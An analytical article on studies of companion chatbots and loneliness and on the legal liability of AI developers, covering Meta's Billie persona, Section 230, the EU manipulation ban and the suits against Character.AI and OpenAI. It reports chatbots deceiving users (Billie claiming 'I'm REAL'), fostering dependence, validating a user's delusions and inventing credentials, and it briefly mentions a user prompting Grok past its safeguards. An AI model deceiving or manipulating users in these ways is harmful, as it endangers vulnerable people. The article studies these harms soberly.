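In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the first large trials of how chatbots affect loneliness (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks in one of three modes (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and with one of three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice).

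The randomly assigned conditions made little difference, and the revised version of the paper reports no significant effect from them. An early version, from March 2025, reported that people using voice were slightly less lonely and dependent than people using text, after adjustment for time spent using the chatbot. That adjustment is risky because people assigned to voice also used the chatbot for longer, so comparing people with equal usage times no longer compares similar groups.

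People who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers took their starting levels into account. Average use was about five minutes a day, but one participant averaged nearly 28.

The finding people most often repeat is that heavy users became lonelier, but it doesn't show that heavy use makes anyone lonely. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users become lonelier during the trial for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, such as a separation. Half of them start using the chatbot heavily, as do 80 of the other 800. Then 56% of the 180 heavy users will have become lonelier, compared with 12% of the light users, even though the chatbot affected nobody's loneliness. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't help, because the separations came later. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether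 using one left the participants as a whole better or worse off.

Following users for longer does not settle whether companion chatbots harm them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with people. Only 439 of the 1,182 users took the second survey, and those who had stopped caring about the app may have been the least likely to return. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions, but such people might have been doing badly anyway.

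*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports a French trial that randomly assigned some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The people who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Because assignment was random, the difference can't be due to lonely people choosing chatbots. The trial had 12,365 participants, and those assigned to the chatbots found the conversations pleasant, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

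This trial is the best evidence so far that regular personal conversations with AI can increase loneliness, but a trial this large can detect changes too small for most people to notice. It also doesn't establish that the chatbot, rather than the task, was responsible, since writing about one's troubles in a diary every day might lower a person's mood too. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that the conversations may sometimes prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to call somebody.

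A smaller Canadian trial did include a writing task for comparison. It assigned 296 first-term university students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal each day for two weeks. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage.

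Other results are neutral or favourable. The same review describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which a companion had no overall effect on loneliness or social health, and a six-week study in which students given a wellness companion felt better than students without one. A companion could relieve loneliness in the short term, as some older users also report, and still have no benefit, or do some harm, after a month. The products also differ, so a wellness app may not have the same effects as a character that begs its users.

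Kirk and colleagues' trial is more informative about dependence because the researchers randomly assigned how relationship-seeking each person's chatbot was. They also separately randomized whether people discussed personal matters or politics and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier chats. To make one model more or less relationship-seeking by exact amounts, they used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal calculations. For four weeks, 2,028 adults talked to one of five versions each weekday. Those with the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Over the month, their sadness at parting grew, while they enjoyed the chatbot less and felt less understood by it. Their loneliness, mood and general well-being were no better than those of people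 with the reserved versions.

The researchers classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. Ordinary ups and downs would put some people in this group even if nothing had changed, so the comparison between versions is more reliable. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a reserved one, about one more showed the pattern. When people also discussed personal matters, as users of companion apps do, it was one more for every 11. Attachment was strongest when the chatbot was moderately relationship-seeking, probably because higher levels put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that moderate level.

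As in pre-release trials, averages can hide serious harm to a few people. If 2% of users were as easy to exploit as those Williams and colleagues simulated, even the French trial would have assigned only about 120 such people to use AI.

### The European ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative systems since February 2025. It covers conduct that no ordinary consumer rule was written for, but its conditions are demanding. Article 5(1)(a) applies when all of the following are true:

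1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The objective or the effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The person therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
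5. This causes significant harm to that person or somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) applies to systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if they use no hidden or deceptive technique. The system must still materially distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The European Commission's guidelines do not require human intent to deceive, only that the system deploys the techniques, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). This is despite the word "purposefully" in the law, which suggests that somebody must have meant to manipulate. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban applies without any intention to manipulate. This fits the wording of the third condition, where an effect is enough. A model that learned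 from ratings to encourage susceptible users could therefore break the law even if its developer wanted only satisfied customers. However, the guidelines don't bind the courts, and a company could argue that a technique nobody chose isn't purposeful.

Significant harm is likely to be harder to prove. A recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, refers to important adverse effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests, and includes harm that accumulates over time. Eighty seconds of unwanted conversation would not qualify, but months of lost sleep and abandoned friendships might. A regulator would have to separate the chatbot's effect from the user's own traits, which most of the studies above could not do. According to the guidelines, companionship systems designed to make users more engaged are also unlikely to cause significant harm if they use no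 manipulative or deceptive practices (Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*).

Had Thongbue Wongbandue lived in Europe after the ban took effect, his case would have been much stronger than a complaint about goodbyes. Billie used a deceptive technique when it claimed to be real, he set out on a journey he would probably not have made otherwise, and he died. Paragraph (b) might apply too, because of his age and the effects of his stroke. It would offer less protection to the grieving widower unless his age made him vulnerable. The guidelines do not count loneliness as a specific social situation, since anyone can experience it. However, a company that uses manipulation to exploit loneliness can still fall under paragraph (a).

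National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, as eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains. Their power to impose these fines began in August 2025, and many member states missed that month's deadline for naming an authority. Earlier in 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million under a different law for processing users' data without a proper legal basis and failing to check their ages.

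## Whose statement is it when a chatbot speaks?

Any case against Meta over what Billie told Thongbue Wongbandue depends on treating the words as Meta's, or at least as words Meta must answer for. But nobody at the company typed "I'm REAL". The author could be the company that runs the chatbot, the user who prompted it, or the people whose writing the developer used to train the model, or the statement could have no author.

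### Four candidates

If the words are the company's, an injured person can sue it much as they could sue a newspaper over an article by its own staff. They still have to prove the other legal requirements, such as that the statement was false and caused harm. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let his defamation claims proceed, according to Claims Journal (2026).

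If the user is the author, the company is more like a typewriter maker. This fits best when the user decided what the chatbot should produce and worked to get it. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes xAI's suit against a South Carolina man who allegedly engineered prompts to defeat the safeguards of its chatbot Grok and generate child sexual abuse material. xAI is also defending claims in several courts, including one in London, over whether it is responsible for what its users make. It could be right about this man and still share the responsibility. But Wongbandue only asked Billie a question, so he can hardly have authored the false answer.

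The chatbot's statements are even harder to attribute to the people whose writing trained the model. Some of them no doubt wrote dialogue in which a woman insists that she is real, but none of them told Wongbandue so, and novelists aren't lying when their characters lie. Attributing the words to these writers matters mainly as a defence for the company, which can then say it merely passed the words on, leaving the injured person with no one worth suing.

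A Munich court ruled on a related case, in which a model draws on web pages as it answers. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had tied two publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to Techdirt's *Liability stories*, the court found that the AI had confused the publishers with other companies and made connections that none of the linked sources contained. The accusation therefore can't be attributed to those sources. The court treated the overview as Google's own content and ordered the company to stop spreading the claims. Google said it would appeal, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle.

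The last possibility is that nobody made the statement. On one view, a statement needs someone who puts it forward as true, and a program that picks likely words doesn't do that. This may be correct about the model, but it would make a strange legal rule. An airline would be liable for a clerk's wrong answer but not a chatbot's, so it could escape liability by replacing its clerks with chatbots. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, avoided a similar result in August 2026. It ruled that under federal hacking law a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing", although it can be hard to tell which person (Techdirt's *Negligence stories*).

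Free speech defences raise the same problem. The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff, interviewed on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026), asked whether the rights in AI output belong to the company, the person prompting it or the person who receives it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not consider requests after travel.

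Moffatt also phoned the airline and learned that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, in Canadian dollars. There is no evidence that anyone on the call discussed late applications. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for $794.98 and $845.38 and applied for the discount on 17 November. After months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link, and the airline did not pay.

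Moffatt, without a lawyer, brought a claim in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided it under the law of negligent misrepresentation, which has five requirements:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. The customer reasonably relied on it.
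5. The reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and his paraphrase became the best-known version of the argument. He called it "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". Comparing the chatbot to a careless employee would not have helped the airline, since it would generally have been liable for an employee's carelessness too.

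The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. The same reasoning would make it harder for Meta to argue that Wongbandue should have trusted the small "AI" label over Billie's answer.

Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, which he calculated as the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fare for the same flights. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, the total was $812.02. He made two $10 arithmetic errors, both of which reduced the award, and his own figures give damages of $670.88.

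The decision became famous, but it doesn't bind any court. In an email to other academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal academic Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". Air Canada contributed to this by relying on its contract terms without producing them. A better-prepared company might have had a real defence based on its terms.

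*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), on Barry Sookman's blog, describes the case as an incremental step from earlier law about pre-programmed tools. But the chatbot may have been repeating a reply that an employee had written in advance, in which case the dispute did not involve machine authorship and the decision may not have gone beyond that earlier law. Air Canada gave no evidence of how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

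### Section 230 and material contribution

An American company may have a defence that Air Canada did not, under a law known as Section 230. Congress passed it after a New York court ruled in 1995 that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". It defines a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A piece of writing can therefore have several providers, and a service has no protection for what it helped to create.

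The leading case on when a website loses Section 230 protection by helping to create users' content is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A website for finding flatmates required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match people. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the site for these questions, which allegedly broke housing law, but did protect it for whatever users wrote in an open comment box. A service loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Correcting the spelling of a libel is not a material contribution, but removing the "not" from "he did not steal the painting" is. The website eventually won the case on other grounds.

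The argument that Section 230 covers a chatbot's output has four premises:

1. The company provides an interactive computer service.
2. The lawsuit treats the company as the publisher or speaker of the chatbot's words.
3. Somebody else provided those words, either the user or the authors of the training text.
4. The company did not contribute materially to what makes them unlawful.

The first premise is easy to defend. The statute covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", so Congress evidently expected some services to process other people's text. The second premise holds for a defamation claim, but a plaintiff may be able to avoid it by suing over the product's design instead of its words.

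The argument usually fails at the third premise. A model's output depends on the prompt and the training text, but a journalist's article also depends on an editor's request and years of reading. The Ninth Circuit also held in *Batzel v. Smith* (2003) that the defence covers material that someone gave a service in circumstances suggesting it was for publication online. A novelist whose book is in a training set did not provide it in such circumstances. In *Defamation by chatbot*, Baughman likewise argues that Section 230 does not protect the new technology.

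Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by the Daily Journal, thinks the Section 230 defence fails because OpenAI is "the publisher of ChatGPT output". The defence is weakened by the fact that OpenAI's own model composed the words. Being a publisher isn't enough to lose protection, since the statute exists to protect companies that publish other people's words. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to accept some of this in 2023, when he told a Senate hearing, "I don’t think Section 230 is even the right framework" (Semafor).

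Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers writing for the firm Katten, make the best case for the fourth premise. Courts have protected tools that suggest keywords or find an audience for an advertisement, because such tools work the same way whether the advertiser is honest or not. The lawyers argue that a generative model should get the same protection because it also works the same way for everyone. But a ghostwriter who accepts every commission on the same terms still writes the books. A company that treats all requests alike has not singled out criminals for help, though it may still have produced the unlawful part itself.

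Another argument for protection is practical. A developer cannot read every reply before its chatbot sends it, just as an online service cannot read millions of posts before they appear. Companies facing constant lawsuits might stop their chatbots from discussing real people. However, a developer can train the model and test how it tends to answer, a kind of control that a message board lacks.

The answer probably depends on the output. When a user asks a chatbot to translate a libellous post, the accusation comes from the post, but a crime the chatbot invents is a new accusation. Many cases fall in between, such as the user-made therapist characters on Meta's AI Studio that invented licence numbers. Users wrote the characters, but Meta's model supplied the numbers, so the users and Meta were probably both responsible "in part". Billie's case is simpler because Meta created the character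 and ran the model.

Even a company with a good Section 230 defence may now have to wait longer for it to succeed. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that the statute provides a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued (Techdirt's *Section 230 stories*). If a court rejects this defence early in a case, the company therefore can't appeal immediately. Cope (2026) objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that platforms will face long and expensive lawsuits (*Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*).

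### Two rulings on scam advertisements

On 24 March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in northern California decided two cases about pump-and-dump schemes on Meta's platforms. In such a scheme, swindlers buy a cheap share, persuade others to buy it so the price rises, and then sell. In these cases, they used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to draw victims into WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers recommended the share.

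In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors bought shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. The price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 over eight days in January 2025 and then fell to 15 cents. The investors say they lost more than $300 million. One advertisement appeared to show Savita Subramanian, a Bank of America strategist, promising returns of 30% to 40% a day.

The investors blamed three of Meta's advertising tools. Flexible Format chooses images and a layout, Dynamic Creative mixes an advertiser's pictures and text into new combinations, and Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to alter images and write new text. The swindlers allegedly used them to run at least 86 versions of the Subramanian advertisement.

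The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of the ruling. Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the swindlers supplied everything unlawful. Seeborg pointed to an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about making 10% a week. The tool added a line the journalist had not written, "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", followed by a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool needed "inspiration from the scammers", but concluded that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

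The plaintiffs in the other case, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), were financial professionals whose identities the swindlers had stolen. Advertisements featuring John Suddeth, an adviser in Florida, led to a group promoting a Chinese healthcare company, whose shares lost about 90% of their value within minutes. The professionals argued that Meta helped develop the advertisements by using machine learning to find the people most likely to respond. The complaint failed. Seeborg called this argument "nothing more than an averment of facilitation", because the swindlers alone had decided to use Suddeth's name and lie about his views.

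| | Bouck v. Meta | Suddeth v. Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | Investors who bought the shares | Professionals whom the swindlers impersonated |
| Meta's alleged part | Its tools generated text and images for the advertisements | Its software chose who would see them |
| Alleged authors | The swindlers and Meta | The swindlers alone |
| Section 230 | No protection at this stage | Protection from most of the claims |
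| Result in March | Claims of negligence, aiding fraud and unjust enrichment went ahead | Seeborg dismissed the case but allowed a new complaint within 21 days |

Both rulings came before any evidence was presented, when a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The rulings differ because the two groups alleged different things, not because Meta had proved anything about its tools. The scammers who impersonated Suddeth may also have used Advantage+ Creative. His lawyers had little way of knowing, since Meta holds the records, and they complained that the full scope of Meta's conduct was hidden.

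Baran and colleagues call it unprecedented to treat such advertisements as Meta's own creation. They would have preferred Seeborg to rule only that Meta might have contributed materially to advertisements someone else created. Either is enough to lose protection under Section 230, but the distinction could matter later in a case. Some laws, including the federal ban on false advertising, don't require proof that the maker of a false statement meant to deceive, while someone who merely helps usually has to know about the wrongdoing to be liable.

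If Meta is partly the author of a sales pitch that a swindler requested, it is surely the author of Billie's "I'm REAL". No swindler requested that statement, and it suited a character Meta had designed. But *Bouck* is one trial judge's ruling, which other judges don't have to follow, and the investors' victory didn't last long.

### How the investors lost anyway

Meta then asked Seeborg to dismiss *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars large state-law class actions over false statements connected with buying or selling certain securities. Meta used the investors' success against them, arguing that if it had helped write the advertisements, the case was about its own false statements, and those statements had led people to buy shares.

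The investors replied that the advertisements only drew them into WhatsApp groups and never mentioned China Liberal. In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Seeborg answered that they were trying "to have it both ways". He reasoned that the 1998 statute applied if the false endorsements had influenced their decision to buy, and that otherwise Meta hadn't caused their losses. He dismissed the case on 11 June but left them free to sue under federal securities law or in another form the statute permits.

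Judge William Orrick of the same court followed this reasoning on 17 July in two similar cases, *Daigneau* and *Irving*, about shares in Ostin Technology and Jayud Global Logistics. The plaintiffs had argued that Meta's involvement ended before anyone bought a share, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta beats two class actions blaming its scam ads* (2026). They have appealed (Mealey's, *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta*, 2026).

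None of these dismissals contradicts what Seeborg wrote about authorship in March, and they have little effect outside the stock market. A widow who bought no shares but lost her savings to a man who didn't exist could still use the *Bouck* argument about Section 230. But unless the investors revive their case, no court will test that argument against evidence of what Meta's tools did for these swindlers.

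A federal securities claim would raise the question of authorship again. The Supreme Court ruled in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) that the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to communicate it. In Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* (2026), the law professor Seth Oranburg suggests that a platform could be the maker if its AI has final control over an advertisement. That is plausible when software assembles 86 versions and nobody approves each one, but much less so if the swindler reviewed them and clicked "publish". The investors would also have to show that Meta acted knowingly or recklessly, which is difficult when software both wrote and checked the advertisements.

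### What a company knows when software does the checking

Seeborg had already faced this difficulty in March, because the claim of aiding fraud required actual knowledge. Under California law, the defendant must know of the particular fraud, not just that swindlers use its platform. Seeborg reasoned that Meta could have learned of the fraud when it reviewed the advertisements, which were so absurd that "even a cursory look" would have aroused suspicion. Meta answered that its review relied heavily on automated systems. Seeborg found this "confounding" and wrote that Meta had chosen to use software and could not claim ignorance on the grounds that it had "tasked some software program with doing the first pass".

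The law professor Eric Goldman thinks Judge Seeborg passed too quickly over the question of when a machine knows something. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on his blog, he suggests two readings of the ruling. Either the software's processing of an advertisement counts as Meta's knowledge, or Meta was wilfully blind, meaning it deliberately avoided finding out. Seeborg didn't properly argue for either. Since companies now use software to screen enormous amounts of material, Goldman wants courts to consider carefully whether doing so should count as wilful blindness.

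Another law professor, Rebecca Tushnet, objects that the ruling in effect lets general knowledge count. In *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, on her blog, she writes that the ruling penalises Meta for having automated review instead of no review. She also notes that if the advertisements were ridiculous at a glance, it is harder for the investors to show that anyone reasonably relied on them.

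It would help to ask how the software rated the Subramanian advertisement. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 advertisements a 70% chance of being fraudulent, and the company has set it to block only those above 90%. If the scores are accurate, the company lets through about 700 frauds. No employee could identify which ones they are, but people chose the threshold, so it would be odd to call the company ignorant. Now suppose the software rated the Subramanian advertisement as harmless. Then no person or program at Meta had identified the fraud. Meta may have been careless to rely on such a poor detector, but that wouldn't mean it knew of the fraud, and the investors had a separate negligence claim for carelessness.

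Singapore's Court of Appeal tried another approach in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over trading programs that had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The court decided what a trading firm knew by looking at what its programmer had known. This works fairly well for a program that follows fixed rules, but less well for a model that learned to recognise fraud from examples, because its developers may be unable to say how it would judge a particular advertisement. Applying this approach to Meta would probably show only that some people there knew such scams were common, and California law treats that general knowledge as insufficient.

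Seeborg also gave a basis for knowledge that does not depend on the review. Meta might have learned of the fraud when a swindler asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement with a celebrity, a secret chat group and enormous profits. This reasoning avoids penalising companies for checking advertisements, but it still assumes that a company understands a request when its program processes it.

Authorship is easier to establish than lying because it doesn't require anyone to have understood the statement. "I'm REAL" can be Meta's statement under Section 230 even if no employee ever read it, and the FTC's test for deception doesn't require intent either. But to accuse Meta of lying to Wongbandue, his family would have to identify someone there who knew what Billie was telling people or didn't care, or persuade a court that a program's processing of the conversation was enough.

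## Defect, negligence and proof of cause

Thongbue Wongbandue's family could win compensation without showing that anyone at Meta had lied to him. In a negligence claim, they would have to prove that Meta owed him a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused his death, and that they suffered a loss the law recognises. In a product liability claim, they would have to prove that the chatbot was a product and that it was defective, instead of proving duty and carelessness, but they would still have to prove cause and loss.

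A product has a manufacturing defect when the maker built one unit badly, such as a bottle with a crack in it. One bad chatbot reply among thousands of good ones is different, because every user gets the same model and the developer chose to have it generate words partly by chance. Plaintiffs therefore usually claim a design defect, which is a flaw in a whole product line that makes it unreasonably dangerous, or a failure to warn.

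### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe in a foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, relies on this idea in its suit against OpenAI. In the complaint, quoted in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the estate argues that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to "validate a user's paranoid delusions".

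California's Supreme Court limited this test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) to failures that people can judge from everyday experience. Most people know that a car shouldn't explode at a red light, but few know how its wheels should behave in a particular kind of collision. Most people would surely expect a chatbot not to tell a frightened man that his mother is plotting against him. OpenAI could answer that its on-screen warning leads users to expect mistakes, but users would take that warning to mean wrong dates and bad arithmetic, not months of support for a delusion.

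Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits compared with a safer, practical alternative. In many states the plaintiff has to identify the alternative. In California, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. This helps someone suing over a language model, because the developer holds the test results. A California jury can also judge the design in hindsight, so the company may be liable even if it did not know of the danger.

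The figures in this example are invented. A companion chatbot has 1 million users, and its characters stay in role whatever a user writes. Ten users a year come to serious harm in conversations with these characters, at an average cost of $2 million each.

| Alternative | Injuries prevented each year | Harm avoided | Cost to company and users | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The character drops its role and gives a crisis line when a user mentions suicide | 4 | $8 million | $3 million | $5 million |
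| Every conversation ends after 30 minutes | 5 | $10 million | $25 million | −$15 million |
| The company withdraws the chatbot | 10 | $20 million | $60 million | −$40 million |

The $3 million is $1 million to build and run the feature plus $2 million for the 200,000 stories it interrupts by mistake, at $10 each. The existing design is defective because dropping the role would prevent more harm than it costs. The company can't defend the design by citing the $60 million that users gain from the chatbot, since users would keep almost all of that gain with the feature. The time limit fails the test, although a plaintiff could object that part of the $25 million is what dependent users would pay to continue a harmful habit.

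*The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the alternative-design test is hard to apply to a language model. An engineer can add a guard to a saw without changing the rest of it, but retraining a model to improve one kind of reply may change many others. Alternatives are easier to propose for features outside the model, such as memory, age checks and rules for ending a conversation.

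Adam Raine's parents propose an alternative design in their suit over his suicide. They allege that OpenAI had technology to block users who wanted copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If true, this is good evidence that the alternative was practical. It is less clear that it was safer, because ending a conversation with someone in crisis could leave that person alone.

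### Failure to warn

A maker may also be liable for failing to warn about a danger it knew or should have known about. The notice "Messages are generated by AI" gave Wongbandue some information about Billie's origin, but did not warn him of the risk of becoming attached to it or of acting on an invitation.

The plaintiff must show that a proper warning would have changed the outcome. Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI after her son Sewell Setzer's suicide, alleged that she would have kept him off the app if she had known its dangers. The defendants objected that she had not described any habit of reading warnings or restricting her son's use of technology. The judge found no authority requiring her to do so at the start of the case, but a parent who never read the existing warnings could still lose this claim at trial. In New Jersey, no warning inside Messenger would have reached Linda Wongbandue,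 who didn't know that her husband was talking to a chatbot.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia's suit produced the best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). In the ruling, filed on 21 May, Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, took Garcia's allegations as true and decided which claims could go ahead.

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, argued that it provided a service and that product liability law doesn't cover words and ideas. Earlier courts had mostly agreed that ideas aren't covered. One rejected a product liability claim from a mother who said a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product when an injured man alleged that it had distracted a driver.

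Conway similarly divided Garcia's complaints into those about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and those about design. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems, gave characters human mannerisms such as stuttering, and did not let users exclude indecent material. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

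The line between expression and design is difficult to apply. A character's stutter consists of words on a screen, yet Conway counted the programming behind it as design. She also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. By that reasoning, a complaint about almost any sentence could become a complaint about design. In Billie's case, "I'm REAL" would be expression, while letting the character make such claims would be a design choice. A court might accept that distinction, but it would be trying largely the same facts either way.

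Garcia also sued Google, which had employed Character.AI's founders before they left to start the company. She alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially helps to build the component into a product and the way this is done makes the product defective. Conway wrote that Garcia had alleged more than the publication of technology for others to imitate, which would not be enough for liability.

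Conway also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly helped Character.AI distribute a defective product. Google employees had warned that people might read too much into a model's words, and Google had refused to release an earlier model publicly. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objects that Conway could not yet consider what Google had done after 2021 to correct these problems. Google could also have known that one model carried a risk without knowing that another company's later product was defective.

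Every defendant argued that the First Amendment gives users a right to receive what the characters write. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she found that it had not explained why words assembled by a language model are speech. She was "not prepared" to decide that they were "at this stage". She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question of whether a person has made an expressive choice if a company leaves the choice to a language model.

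The free-speech group FIRE calls the judge's analysis in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* "cursory". The criticism has some merit, because a reader's interest in receiving words may not depend on how they were produced. But even a ruling that the output was speech would not automatically have ended the case, because courts hold people liable for fraud and defamation, which consist of speech.

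Lawyers and reporters often say the order decided much more than it did. *Judge* (Mealey's, 2025) reported the first three claims in this table, and Tech Justice Law Project, one of the organisations behind Garcia's suit, made the fourth.

| Common account | What Conway decided |
|---|---|
| A chatbot is a product | The app is a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas in the conversations |
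| Its output is not protected speech | The defendants had not yet shown that it was |
| Google's involvement makes it liable | Google could be liable if Garcia proved her allegations |
| The founders were within the court's jurisdiction | Garcia could look for evidence on this, and the founders could object again after 90 days |

In July 2025 Conway refused to allow an early appeal. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). No court decided whether the app was defective or caused Setzer's death. Other plaintiffs can still use Conway's order, but only as one trial judge's view of what they may try to prove.

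### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, alleging wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. In November the company replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also cited his statements that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using ChatGPT, and argued that a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Elsewhere OpenAI has called ChatGPT a software-based service rather than a product. Character.AI had only partly succeeded with the same argument.

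In an order dated 3 February 2026, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated Raine's case with 11 others. Coordination lets one judge manage cases that share evidence and legal questions, but each plaintiff still has to prove an individual injury. OpenAI supported coordination. Raine's father and the estate of Soelberg's mother opposed it, possibly because they expected it to delay their cases. Murphy did pause all 12 cases until a judge was assigned to manage them.

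The lawyers who asked for coordination allege that ChatGPT fostered dependence through a combination of features: it remembered intimate details, imitated empathy, flattered users, pressed them to keep talking and was available at any hour. Blaming a combination makes it easier to explain how someone deteriorated over months, but harder to identify the change that would have prevented it. Removing the memory, for example, would also affect people who use it to plan their work.

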